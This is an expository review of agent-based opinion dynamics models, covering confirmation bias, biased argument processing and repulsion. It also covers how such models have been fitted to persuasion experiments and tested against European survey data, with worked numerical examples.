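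Multiplying by p makes the agent resist. An answer it considers impossible stays impossible, whatever it hears. If the two agents' opinions do not overlap at all, neither changes its opinion.

An opinion about a quantity such as a date is a bell curve, and its peak is the answer the agent would give. The table shows how far the peak moves when both agents are equally unsure and w is 0.5. Distances are in standard deviations of the agent's own curve.

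| Distance to the other opinion | Movement of the peak | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Moderately distant opinions move the agent most, as some persuasion experiments have found. Distance is measured relative to the agent's uncertainty, so a confident agent ignores opinions that would influence an unsure one. The values of α for nearby opinions are also close to those in the advice experiments, though this depends on w, which Allahverdyan and Galstyan treat as a free parameter. Schultze and colleagues found that people also give little weight to advice very close to their own estimate, and the rule does not reproduce this. It gives such advice the most weight, and the agent moves little only because the advice is already close to its own opinion.

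The order of messages also affects an agent's final belief. An agent that thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true meets someone certain that it is false, then someone certain that it is true. With a w of 0.5, its belief falls to 37% and then rises to 53%, so the second speaker has more influence. Psychologists often expect confirmation bias to give the first message more influence, because it should prejudice people against the second, but Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule includes the bias without producing that effect.

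The plain averaging rule with an α of 0.3 also produces an order effect, taking the same agent from 50% to 35% and then to 54.5%, so the effect is not evidence for this particular rule. In experiments, the last message tends to count most when people answer straight away, and the first when time has passed. Allahverdyan and Galstyan acknowledge that their model lacks the slower memory process that could explain this switch.

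A w above 1 gives the other agent's opinion a negative weight. With a w of 1.2, an agent who puts the chance of rain at 20% and hears 80% from the other agent drops to 13%, which is a backfire effect.

### Agents who misread evidence

In the models above, agents respond to opinions, none of which need be correct. In *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), an agent uses a series of signals to judge which of two hypotheses is true. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ. If the agent already leans towards one hypothesis, it has probability q of misreading each signal against that hypothesis as supporting it. The agent is unaware of these errors and applies Bayes' rule to the signals as it perceives them.

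The 70–30 bags show when such an agent recovers from a mistake. Suppose the bag is mostly red but the agent has come to favour blue. Red chips make up 70% of the draws. With a q of 0.2, the agent sees 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the chips as red, which is still a majority, so its belief eventually turns round. With a q of 0.4, it sees only 42% as red and grows ever surer that the bag is mostly blue. In general the agent recovers when θ × (1 − q) is more than a half, or

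q < 1 − 1/(2θ)

which is 0.29 for these bags. For 60–40 bags the limit is 0.17, so a weaker bias is enough to trap the agent when evidence is weaker.

Above the limit, the bag an agent settles on depends partly on luck. An agent with a q of 0.4 that starts at 50% has about a 13% chance of becoming practically certain of the wrong bag, however many chips it sees. If q is 1, the first chip determines which bag it settles on, and the chance of settling on the wrong one is 30%.

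This agent is overconfident because it counts some contrary evidence as support. An agent who gave all evidence too little weight would learn slowly but end up right. People do not seem to misread contrary chips as support. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, they overreacted to draws that went against a strong prior. The rule is more plausible for messages that people have to interpret, such as a news report, but q is an assumption there too.

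*A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias* (Nishi and Masuda, 2013) models agents with this bias who send signals to one another. There is no true answer, and θ is now how reliably a signal conveys the sender's opinion. With no misreading (q = 0), 100 agents agreed in all 1,000 runs, about half the time on each side. Two agents are sure to agree eventually only if q is below the same limit, 1 − 1/(2θ), but 100 agents agreed in every run only when q was close to 0.

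Large groups divide more easily because their members can find support. In an evenly split population, half the signals an agent receives favour its own side. If it misreads even a few of the rest as support, it perceives mostly agreement, so both camps grow more certain. A lone dissenter receives almost only opposing signals and must misread about half of them (q ≈ 0.5) to hold out. Nishi and Masuda found roughly this value when they started the simulation with one convinced dissenter.

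### Agents who filter evidence

Misreading turns contrary evidence into support. An agent could instead play it down. Sobkowicz (2017), in *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases*, gave each agent a spread of belief over a scale from −1 to 1 and a source of information centred on the true value, 0.6. Before applying Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the information by a filter:

filter = f × own present belief + (1 − f) × a constant

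When f is 0, all information reaches the agent unchanged. When f is 1, information about a position counts only to the extent that the agent already believes in that position.

The simulations had 3,000 agents in three groups, which Sobkowicz called leftists, centrists and rightists. The rightists began nearest the truth. With no filter, every agent reached the truth, although those with very narrow beliefs kept them for a long time and then switched suddenly. When f was 1, beliefs froze within ten steps and the groups stayed where they were. Near-consensus required f to be around 0.02 or less.

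A filter this strong makes an agent more certain even when it receives information that favours no position. The agent still multiplies its belief by itself, which narrows the spread by a factor of 1.4, or by a factor of 32 after ten such encounters. In Troutman and Shanteau's experiment, by contrast, people became less sure after seeing an empty draw.

Agents with strong filters can learn if they do not become too certain. They processed the information at only 30% of encounters, and in one version their beliefs partly widened again at the remaining encounters, without changing their average opinion. The leftists reached the truth within a few hundred steps when beliefs kept 30% or less of their narrowed shape at each of those encounters, but the groups remained divided when beliefs kept more than about 90%.

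Sobkowicz also tried a filter based on the average belief of the agent's group, to represent people who want to fit in politically. When f was 0.43, all the leftists stayed near their original position. When f was 0.42, enough of them moved towards the evidence to change the group's average, and the rest followed. A population near this tipping point would be very hard to predict, since no survey could measure f to two decimal places. Sobkowicz assumed the values of f and the memory parameter, and suggested that psychologists might establish whether people's uncertainty resets.

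### Accepting and declining arguments

Banisch and Wessels (2024), in *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*, analyse a model by Banisch and Hawal Shamon in which agents exchange arguments about a proposal. There are M arguments for the proposal and M against, and each agent considers each argument either true or false. An agent's opinion is the number of arguments it accepts in favour minus the number it accepts against, divided by M, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

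At each step one agent tells another what it thinks of a single argument, chosen at random. The listener accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × o × v))

where o is the listener's opinion and v is 1 if accepting would move it towards the proposal and −1 if it would move it away. β is the strength of biased processing. When it is 0, the listener accepts everything half the time. The table gives the probabilities for a listener at 0.5.

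| β | Accepts an agreeable argument | Accepts a disagreeable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |

The rule turns the biased assimilation seen in the death penalty experiments into changes of opinion, so agents with a β above 0 become more extreme on average when they hear equally many new arguments on each side. Direct measurements of opinion have seldom shown this.

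Banisch and Wessels worked out the average change in an agent's opinion o when it listens to an agent with opinion s:

average change = [s − o + tanh(β × o / 2) × (1 − o × s)] / (4M)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The first term, s − o, is the averaging rule. The second term pushes the listener further in the direction it already leans. Suppose M is 4 and β is 3. A listener at 0.4 who talks to someone at 0.2 becomes more favourable by 0.018 on average, even though the speaker is less favourable. This happens because the speaker holds some supporting arguments that are new to the listener, and the listener accepts these more readily than the objections.

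With a β of 5, the same listener moves slightly away from an opponent whose opinion is −0.4. This happens because the opponent also accepts a few arguments in favour of the proposal, and the listener takes up those while declining most of the others. An experimenter who recorded only the two opinions might infer a zone of rejection, although no agent in the model rejects a source or does the opposite of what it hears.

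When β is 0, all agents end up neutral. A small positive β produces consensus at one of the extremes, because agents who share a leaning keep supplying each other with arguments for it. A larger β produces two opposed camps of about equal size.

The researchers explained this shift by reducing the population to two equal groups with opinions x and −x. Neither group moves if

x = tanh(β × x / 2)

This equation has a nonzero solution only when β is above 2, and the division is stable against small disturbances only when β is above about 2.6. At a β of 3, the two camps are at about −0.86 and 0.86. In simulations, division became the dominant outcome at a β of about 3 with the formula for the average change, and between 4 and 5 with the full model, which includes individual arguments. The full model's two camps eventually collapse into an extreme consensus, though the time this takes grows exponentially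 with β.

Unlike most parameters of this kind, β has been estimated experimentally, and the estimate appears in the next chapter. Anyone using it has to check the opinion scale. If opinions run from −M to M instead of from −1 to 1, the same behaviour corresponds to a β that is M times smaller, so a β of 1 on a scale from −4 to 4 equals a β of 4 here.

### Several theories in one equation

These models differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell which assumption causes a given result. Starnini and colleagues deal with this by sorting models according to the mechanism of opinion change, and treat moving towards an opinion, moving away from it and preferring similar opinions as separate mechanisms. In 2021 Jan Lorenz, Martin Neumann and Tobias Schröder went a step further and wrote several psychological theories of attitude change as settings of a single equation. Its core is

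change = α × λ^k / (λ^k + D^k) × (message − ρ × own opinion)

where D is the distance between the message and the agent's opinion. The fraction makes distant messages less influential. At a distance of λ the influence is half its maximum, and k sets how abruptly it falls. If λ is 0.3 and k is 2, a message 0.6 away keeps 20% of its influence. If k is 20, it keeps about a millionth, and the rule is in practice a confidence bound of 0.3.

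When the parameter ρ is 1, the last bracket is the distance to the message and the agent moves towards it, as in the averaging rule. When ρ is 0, the agent adds the message to its opinion, so an agent at 0.4 that hears 0.2 moves up. This second case resembles accumulating evidence and the average behaviour of the argument model. Experiments in which people hear a milder version of their own view could distinguish the two settings. Most persuasion studies use opposing or more extreme messages, for which both settings predict movement in the same direction.

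Lorenz and his co-authors used the equation in simulations, varying its parameters to see what kind of society each setting produces. Parameter values for real people have to come from other sources.

### Beliefs tied to other beliefs

All these rules treat each opinion in isolation. A person may also resist changing one belief because it fits with others they hold. Jonas Dalege, Mirta Galesic and Henrik Olsson developed a theory in which beliefs form a network, both within a person's mind and between people. Inconsistent beliefs cause a person discomfort, especially when they pay attention to the inconsistency, and they tend to change their beliefs to reduce it.

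In a simple version with binary beliefs, suppose someone believes that a vaccine is safe, and this belief is linked to three others: that doctors are honest, that regulators are competent, and that their friends accept the vaccine. Each link adds 1 to the log odds of the vaccine belief if the person holds the linked belief and subtracts 1 if they do not. If they hold all three, the log odds are 3, a probability of 95%. A report of side effects that subtracts 2 lowers the probability to 73%. Without any links, the same report would lower it from 50% to 12%.

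So far the links act just like a strong prior, and the person gives the report its full weight (c = 1). But if the report later fades from memory while the other beliefs remain, those beliefs pull the belief about the vaccine back to 95%. This resembles stubbornness, except that the person is anchored to their other beliefs instead of their initial opinion. If the person then loses trust in both doctors and regulators, the log odds fall to −1 and the belief drops to 27% without any new evidence about the vaccine. Such networks could therefore explain why persuasion on a single question often wears off, and why people sometimes change their minds abruptly after years of resistance.

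The strengths of the links between beliefs are difficult to measure. Researchers usually estimate them from correlations between people's answers to many survey questions. But two beliefs can correlate across a population because the same newspapers promote both, even if no individual would feel any strain holding one without the other. A stronger test would be to change one belief experimentally and check whether the linked beliefs also change.

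## Fitting models to experiments and testing them on survey data

Modellers assumed most of the parameter values described so far. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) attributes the shortage of measured values partly to the difficulty of designing a controlled experiment that resembles a real conversation. A few research teams have nevertheless run experiments on contested opinions to obtain rules for simulated agents. Others have searched for parameter values that reproduce the opinions of a whole population. The models that researchers later tested on new surveys have done badly.

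### Moving away from distant or disliked people

In Jager and Amblard's model, agents move away from opinions that are too far from their own. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested whether people do this. In their first study, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands rated their opinions from 0 to 100 on 31 issues that had no correct answer. Each student then saw another student's opinion on one issue, said how much they would probably like that person, and rated their own opinion again. The students did this seven to nine times with different issues and people, which gave 617 encounters.

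Students moved more when the other person's opinion was further from their own. On the fitted curve, an opinion 40 points away moved them by 8 points on average and one 80 points away moved them by 17, so the influence weight α was about 0.2 at both distances. Adding terms that would let the curve bend away from the other person at large distances did not improve the fit. Students who already agreed with the other person moved away by about 4 points, but this is weak evidence of repulsion because someone at a distance of zero can only move away, so any random variation in their second answer would have the same effect.

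The second study tested the effect of dislike. Each of 100 students from all faculties met up to nine partners through a computer. In 470 of the 850 encounters, the researchers tried to make the partner unappealing by telling the student that the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by letting the other down), or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, students in these encounters moved towards it 33% of the time, did not move 58% of the time, and moved away 9% of the time. In the other encounters, the figures were 35%, 58% and 7%.

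This was a mild test of dislike. Students rated how much they liked their partners at an average of 57 out of 100 after the treatment and 60 without it, where 50 was neutral. The results show that liking someone slightly less does not drive people away from that person's opinion, but they provide little evidence about the effect of real hostility.

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, looked for larger disagreements. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands with an interest in politics. Participants rated their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinational companies, read a short argument about each, and rated their opinions again. They also estimated the position of the argument's author on the same scale. The researchers described the responses with a rule that includes several theories as special cases:

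change = α × (1 − γ × distance) × (other opinion − own opinion)

Opinions run from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, this is the averaging rule. When γ is between 0 and 1, distant opinions have a smaller weight. When γ is above 1, people move away from any opinion more than 1/γ from their own. The estimates were 0.21 for α and about 1.24 for γ, so people move away from opinions that differ from their own by more than about 80% of the scale. The table compares the average movement implied by the two teams' estimates, on a scale of 100 points.

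| Distance to the other opinion | Movement, Takács and colleagues, first study | Movement, Keijzer and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 80 | 17 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | −5 |

The negative number in the last row means movement away from the other opinion, or repulsion. Keijzer and colleagues call their evidence for it weak, and both estimates were very uncertain. Repulsion is hard to observe because people who strongly disagree with an argument are often already at one end of the scale and cannot move further away. Before reading, 19% of answers were at an end. The researchers therefore assumed that an answer at an end could hide a more extreme opinion, so their estimate of repulsion depends partly on movements that people could not report on the scale.

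The wording of the argument also mattered. Each argument came in two versions, one with words that appeal to people who care most about harm and fairness, and one with words about loyalty, authority and purity. Earlier research had linked the first set of values with the left and the second more with the right. When the wording matched their politics, participants moved towards the argument at every distance. According to the fitted model, strongly right-wing participants moved away from left-wing wording even when they already agreed with the argument's position. This effect had disappeared a week later among the 62 people who answered a follow-up survey. The overall change in opinion had not shrunk, which is unusual for a persuasion experiment, but 62 people are too few to draw firm conclusions.

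In the researchers' second study, 272 people read statements that participants in the first study had written. About a third of the 272 read nothing on one of the two topics, and their answers on that topic changed about as much as those of people who had read a statement. The researchers therefore could not distinguish influence from ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

Keijzer and colleagues then put the estimates from the first study into a simulation. It had 50 agents with random opinions, and each heard only from the agents most similar to it, as if an algorithm chose its news. Before they had any estimates, they had shown that exposing such agents to a wider range of opinions could either unite or divide them, depending on how readily they repelled one another. In the calibrated version, the program drew new values of α and the distance effect for each encounter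 from the range the data allowed. Over 10,000 runs, agents who heard from a wider range of others ended up less polarized.

Repulsion was rare in these simulations. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, only 4% of randomly chosen pairs are more than 80% of the scale apart. Jager and Amblard's agents also came to agree when they had this repulsion threshold and attracted one another over most of the remaining range. Keijzer and colleagues warn that a population might behave differently if it starts out polarized or if people with extreme views speak up more often. Their conclusion also depends on the study that found an influence, and the second study found none.

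### Whether extremists need to be stubborn

Many modellers assume that people with extreme opinions are harder to persuade. *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data* (Carpentras, Maher and colleagues, 2022) found some support for this. Participants said whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement and how strongly, from 1 to 10. They then learned whether a partner agreed, but not how strongly, and answered again.

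The partner's opinion had a very weak but statistically significant influence. People with extreme opinions changed them much less than people with neutral ones. About 4% of the time, participants switched between agreeing and disagreeing while keeping the same strength of opinion, so that, for example, a strong supporter became a strong opponent. Merely asking for an opinion was enough to shift it, at least on unfamiliar topics.

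The researchers built these effects into a model that produced polarization in populations that started without it, and a lasting wide spread of opinions. *Opinion dynamics simulation from real world data*, a published program with the same kind of rules, pairs agents at random. An agent's opinion moves slightly towards its partner's, sometimes flips, and fluctuates at random by an amount that depends on its starting value.

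Such fluctuations can produce polarization without any persuasion. Suppose that in each round an agent near the middle of the scale has a 40% chance of moving a step, and an agent with a strong opinion has a 10% chance. Because agents leave the middle positions faster, the distribution is stable only when each strong position holds four times as many agents as each middle one. A survey of this population would show two large camps, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the camps had repelled each other.

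Extreme opinions were more stable than moderate ones in the laboratory, but it is less certain that this holds elsewhere. In panel surveys lasting up to 13 years, people with extreme attitudes were more likely to change than moderates, and tended to become more moderate. Both findings could be right, since someone may repeat a strong answer minutes later and still soften over several years. Random variation in answers may also account for some of the softening.

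Duggins (2014), in a preprint of *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics*, simulated agents who become harder to influence as their opinions become more extreme. When all agents were tolerant, the extremists still drifted slowly to the centre, so their resistance alone did not keep the population divided. When some agents moved away from opinions they could not tolerate, most of the population first became moderate, but about 2% became as extreme as possible and stayed extreme long enough to pull society into two camps.

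*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) tested the assumption about extremists with a different effect. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme view than their average beforehand. Psychologists call this group polarization, although the group moves together rather than splitting. In a model where any two agents influence each other equally, the average opinion never changes, so modellers usually reproduce the effect by giving extremists more influence over moderates than moderates have over them.

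In the experiment, 198 groups of three discussed online how much to bet on an American football game, from $0 to $7. The members of each group had already chosen the same team but different amounts. Bookmakers give the weaker team, the underdog, a head start called the spread, so a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than the spread. Among the 169 groups that agreed on an amount, those that backed the favourite tended to bet more than their initial average, while those that backed the underdog did not. If bigger bettors were simply more stubborn, both kinds of group should have moved up.

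Gabbay's explanation is that people decide how much to bet but argue about who will win the game. His model first converts each bet into the bettor's implied probability that their team will beat the spread, which is 50% for a $0 bet, 61% for $3.50 and 70% for $7. It then converts this into the probability that the favourite will win outright. With a six-point spread, his formulas give the following values.

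| Bet | Favourite's chance of winning, according to its backers | Favourite's chance of winning, according to the underdog's backers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 68% | 68% |
| $3.50 | 78% | 57% |
| $7 | 84% | 48% |

The middle person's bet is halfway between the other two in dollars, but their argument is not always halfway. Among the favourite's backers, this person is about 9 points from the most cautious member and 6 from the boldest, so the two larger bettors find each other's arguments more acceptable and converge first. In the model, hearing similar views also makes people less open to distant ones, so the pair is hard to move by the time they turn to the third member, who moves up to join them. Among the underdog's backers, the gaps are 11 and 9 points, and small chance differences can easily decide which pair forms.

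The model has three adjustable numbers, one for people's attitude to risk and two for how open they are to distant views at the start and at the end. Gabbay chose the values that best matched the groups' average bets. If the model were right, chance alone would produce a fit at least this poor about a third of the time, so the data do not contradict it. He did not test the model on any other groups. Betting on football also involves less conviction than politics, where extremists may be harder to move. But the experiment shows that a modeller can't infer that extremists are stubborn just because a group became more extreme.

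### Arguments about energy

Biased processing is another mechanism that can make opinions more extreme. In the argument model described in the previous chapter, the parameter β determines how much more readily an agent accepts an argument that fits its current opinion. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, estimated β from an experiment and then from the opinions of the same people as a group, to see whether the two estimates agreed.

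The experiment took place in 2017 with 1,078 people in Germany. They rated six ways of generating electricity (coal, gas, biomass, solar fields, onshore wind turbines and offshore wind turbines) from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). Each person then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the six and rated it again. The researchers simulated the same experiment with artificial participants and looked for the β that predicted the changes in opinion most accurately.

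The best value of β was about 0.5, and the estimates for single technologies ranged from about 0.25 to 0.7. With a β of 0.5, someone with an opinion of 2 accepts 73% of supporting arguments and 27% of opposing ones. For all six technologies, a model with some bias predicted the changes better than one with none.

On the scale from −1 to 1 used in the previous chapter, this is a β of 2, about half the value at which the full model began to usually end in division. With a bias of this size, agents who heard arguments only from one another would all move to the same extreme.

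Real opinions about these technologies were more spread out than that, so the researchers added a source of outside information that favours neither side. At each encounter, an agent receives a random argument from this source with probability ρ and otherwise hears from another agent. The researchers tried 936 combinations of β and ρ, ran each 25 times with 500 agents, and compared the results with the 1,078 people's first ratings of each technology.

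For every technology, some combination reproduced the ratings almost perfectly. The best-fitting β was again moderate and usually not far from the experimental estimate. Gas and biomass had the lowest β by both methods, but the order of the other technologies differed between the methods.

Balanced information from the outside source unexpectedly made division possible at lower values of β than in a population whose members heard only from each other, so neutral news does not always moderate opinions. Biased agents accept mostly the information that suits them, and a balanced supply probably keeps a minority from running out of arguments for its side.

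The agreement between the two estimates of β is encouraging, because the experiment and the survey could have required quite different values. But it is weaker evidence than the six near-perfect fits suggest. The researchers chose the best ρ for each technology and allowed the simulated distribution to be reversed, since chance decides which side the agents end up favouring. Opinions on five of the six technologies were also one-sided in a similar way, so the model had to reproduce only two basic shapes. Banisch and Shamon are fairly confident that such models should include a moderate bias, but less confident about how they modelled the agents' influence on each other, because other models might fit the data equally well.

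### Why matching one distribution is a weak test

In the published version of his model, Duggins (2017) used the same approach for American politics. His agents influence one another, try to conform or stand out, and become committed to their earlier beliefs. They kept a wide range of opinions, which he calls strong diversity, whereas many simpler models end with one or two tight clusters. He found settings that produced final opinions closely resembling those in American survey data.

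A model that closely matches the survey distribution is better than one that cannot produce realistic opinions at all. But the match doesn't show how the population got there, because very different processes can produce the same distribution. Suppose 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it in two surveys two years apart. Nobody may have changed their mind, or 15% of supporters may have become opponents while 22.5% of opponents became supporters, which moves 9% of the population in each direction and leaves the totals unchanged. A campaign to change opinions would have very different prospects in these two populations.

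Panel surveys can distinguish the two cases, so Gestefeld and Lorenz calibrated a model in 2023 on both the distribution of opinions and the transitions between answers. This is more demanding than matching the distribution alone, because a model can get the totals right while the wrong people change their answers. Much of the change in panel answers is still temporary, and this method does not remove that problem.

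A model can also be tested on how a distribution of opinions changes over time. Devia and Giordano sorted survey results into five types: perfect consensus, consensus, polarization, clustering and dissensus. They then tabulated which type followed which, in the data and in the model. A model can do well on this test by producing the right kind of change, without matching exact percentages. But the five types are coarse, so a population can change a good deal without leaving its type. *Classification-Based Opinion Formation Model Embedding Agents’ Psychological Traits* (Devia Pinzon and Giordano, 2023) presents their own model, which gives each agent psychological traits.

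*Using Agent Based Modelling to Integrate Data on Attitude Change* compares a well-known model by Deffuant and others with one that also draws on experiments about social influence and that its developer designed to fit attitude data better. Fitting data better is different from predicting it. Carpentras (2025), in *Mass Validation of Opinion Dynamics Models*, complains that most opinion models have never been tested against real-world data, and that even those described as realistic have often only been adjusted to fit it.

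### Four models and the no-change test

In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Samuel Moor-Smith and Dino Carpentras therefore tested how well models predict survey results. They used the early rounds of a survey to choose each model's parameter values, gave the model the results of one later round, and used it to predict the next. They compared four models: the two with a confidence bound, by Deffuant and by Hegselmann and Krause; the one that Carpentras and his colleagues had derived from their experiment; and Duggins's.

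They measured a prediction's error by how far, on average, people would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If every answer were 0.1 higher than predicted, the error would be 0.1. An error of 0.1 could be good or bad depending on how much opinions change from round to round, so they compared each model with the no-change model, which predicts that the next round will be identical to the last:

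score = 1 − (model's total error / no-change model's total error)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as assuming no change scores 0. If the no-change model's errors add up to 0.4 and another model's add up to 0.3, the other model scores 0.25. A model whose errors add up to 0.5 scores −0.25, which means it predicts worse than assuming no change. The no-change model's total error also measures how much opinions moved over the period, which Moor-Smith and Carpentras call opinion drift.

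To check that the procedure could work, the researchers first used each model to generate 100 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 agents and ten rounds. They fitted the model to the first five rounds and tested it on the rest. When opinions had changed enough, the fitting program found values that reproduced the changes about as well as the true values did. For three of the models, moderate random noise lowered the scores but did not ruin them.

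When few opinions change, even the correct model could predict worse than a model that assumes no change. Suppose only one pair of agents met between two rounds. The no-change model is wrong about that pair. The correct model is likely to pick a different pair at random, so it is wrong about both pairs. A model with more randomness needs more opinion change before its predictions become useful. Duggins's model was an extreme case. When the researchers reran it with the same settings that had generated the data, it did worse than the no-change model 72% of the time. Each run gives the agents new personal traits, and the settings fix only the averages and spreads of those traits.

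In such cases the fitting program avoided losing by choosing values that stopped the agents from influencing each other. In Deffuant's model, it could do this by reducing the number of meetings almost to zero or making the confidence bound tiny. In Duggins's model, it reduced the distance over which agents could reach each other.

The real data came from the European Social Survey, which has run about every two years since 2002. The researchers used the eleven countries that had followed the standard procedure in all eleven rounds. Many questions showed hardly any change, so they kept only questions whose drift added up to at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. From these they chose six:

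| Question | Country |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | Hungary |
| Happiness | Portugal |
| Religious belief | Portugal |
| Attitude to immigration | United Kingdom |
| Trust in the United Nations | Slovenia |
| Satisfaction with democracy | Finland |

All four models scored around zero on all six questions. None consistently did better than assuming no change, and the fitted values again tended to stop opinions in the models from changing. The model derived from an experiment did no better than the others, although its rules were based on observations of people changing their answers.

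On the artificial data, a drift of 0.3 was enough for the fitting program to find the right values when the model was correct. The researchers therefore conclude that weak signals do not explain the freezing, and that real opinions change in ways the four models cannot represent. However, a drift of 0.3 over ten intervals is only 0.03 per interval, or 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of that change is sampling error, because each round questions different people. Two random samples of 1,500 people from an unchanged population would typically differ by about 0.01 on this measure.

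Freezing would also be expected if the averages moved. When two agents meet in Deffuant's model, they move the same distance in opposite directions, so the population's average never changes. If a country's average attitude to immigration rose by 0.03 while the spread stayed the same, no setting of the model could produce that rise. Any influence between agents would only pull their opinions closer together and make the prediction worse, so the best setting would be no influence. Recessions, wars and changes of government could plausibly move answers about happiness or democracy, but none of the four models includes them. Moor-Smith and Carpentras do not separate changes in the average from changes in the spread, so it is uncertain how much changes in the average contribute to freezing.

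They mention several limits. Their score favours models that give nearly the same result every time, so a good model of an unpredictable process could lose to a worse but steadier one. They used repeated surveys of different people instead of tracking the same population over time. They treated each opinion as a single number, which they regard as an oversimplification. They tested four models on six questions, so other models, or the same ones with outside events added, may do better.

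If a model in which opinions never change fits survey data well, that is not evidence that people do not influence one another. In the experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, where participants revised their answers within minutes of seeing the others', the averaging rule predicted the revised answers better than an assumption of no change. A survey repeated after two years shows only the lasting effects of the conversations, news and second thoughts in between.

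### Distortions between an experiment and a parameter

If a model fails on survey data, its rule may be wrong, or only its parameter values may be wrong. Those values can change unnoticed at several steps between an experiment and a simulation.

The response scale can distort estimates of α, the fraction of the distance a person moves towards another opinion. Models treat the distance from 0.1 to 0.5 as equal to the distance from 0.5 to 0.9, but people may need a much stronger feeling to move from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5. Suppose instead that a person's answer is the square of their true opinion. Someone with a true opinion of 0.5 who hears 0.9 and moves halfway, to 0.7, would report a change from 0.25 to 0.49 towards an opinion reported as 0.81, and the researcher would calculate an α of 0.43. Someone who starts at 0.9, hears 0.5 and also moves to 0.7 would appear to have an α of 0.57. The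 researcher would wrongly conclude that people move down more easily than up, when they are equally open in both directions.

Confidence bounds are just as sensitive to the scale. On this distorted scale, agents with true opinions of 0.1 and 0.5 are 0.24 apart, and agents with true opinions of 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.56 apart. With a bound of 0.5, only the first pair influence each other in the simulation. *Propagation of measurement error in opinion dynamics models* examines how such errors carry through Deffuant's model and notes that measuring opinions involves other kinds of error besides random noise. Banisch and Shamon avoided part of the problem by giving their agents as many possible opinions as their survey had answer options.

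Random errors in people's answers can also make influence look stronger than it is. When an answer that was too high by chance falls back, the change looks like influence if the person has just heard a lower opinion. Suppose each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true distances between people and the opinions they hear have a standard deviation of 30. If everyone ignored what they heard, a line fitted to the data would give an α of 0.1. With a true α of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.19.

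Researchers can detect this effect with a control group that sees no opinion. Keijzer and colleagues included one in their second study, and most of the apparent influence disappeared in the comparison. Takács and colleagues compared encounters with and without unpleasant information about the partner, but the students always saw an opinion. Their α of about 0.2 is therefore probably somewhat too high, though errors of the size in the example would not explain all of it.

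The choice of topic can push estimates in either direction. Moussaïd and colleagues avoided emotional topics, and even the teams who studied contested opinions avoided the most heated ones. Keijzer and colleagues wanted topics that divided left from right but on which people might still move, and Takács and colleagues chose clear and important issues on which students' opinions varied widely. In a review of earlier work, Keijzer and colleagues observe that experiments have found repulsion fairly regularly on topics with strong party loyalties, but not on more trivial topics. A modeller who wants to simulate an election campaign may therefore need values from experiments on topics with strong party loyalties. *How polarization extends to new topics* takes a step in this direction with a model, derived from experimental data, in which an agent's response depends on its political group.

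Influence may also weaken after the first encounter, as it did in the experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues. When Takács and colleagues gave students a second message from the same person, the students moved in the same direction but much less. With a constant α of 0.2, the second movement should be only 20% smaller than the first, because the first closes a fifth of the distance. Takács and colleagues conclude that a constant weight is a questionable assumption for repeated meetings. Banisch and Shamon did not question their participants again weeks later and recommend that future experiments do so.

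Surveys also do not record how often people discuss an issue. For the two models in which agents meet in pairs, Moor-Smith and Carpentras let the fitting program choose the number of encounters, so even a perfect laboratory measurement of α would not have prevented freezing.

An average α also hides the encounters in which people do not change their opinions at all, which were the majority in the second study by Takács and colleagues. *A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model* instead makes simulated agents follow the changes recorded in experiments. This preserves the mixture of large changes and no change, but also any error in the recorded answers.

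People may also differ from one another in lasting ways. Keijzer and colleagues drew new parameter values at every encounter, so no agent in their simulation was consistently stubborn, and they suggest that consistent differences could deepen polarization. The estimate of β for energy doesn't account for such differences either. If everyone in a group has a β of 0.5, people with an opinion of 2 accept 73% of supporting arguments. The average at that opinion would also be 73% in a group where half the people have no bias and the other half have a β of 1.6. The difference could matter, because in the simulations a β well above 1 kept two camps apart for a long time and a β of 0.5 did not. The two groups would be easier to tell apart at the ends of the scale, where the mixed group would accept about 75% of supporting arguments and the uniform group 88%.
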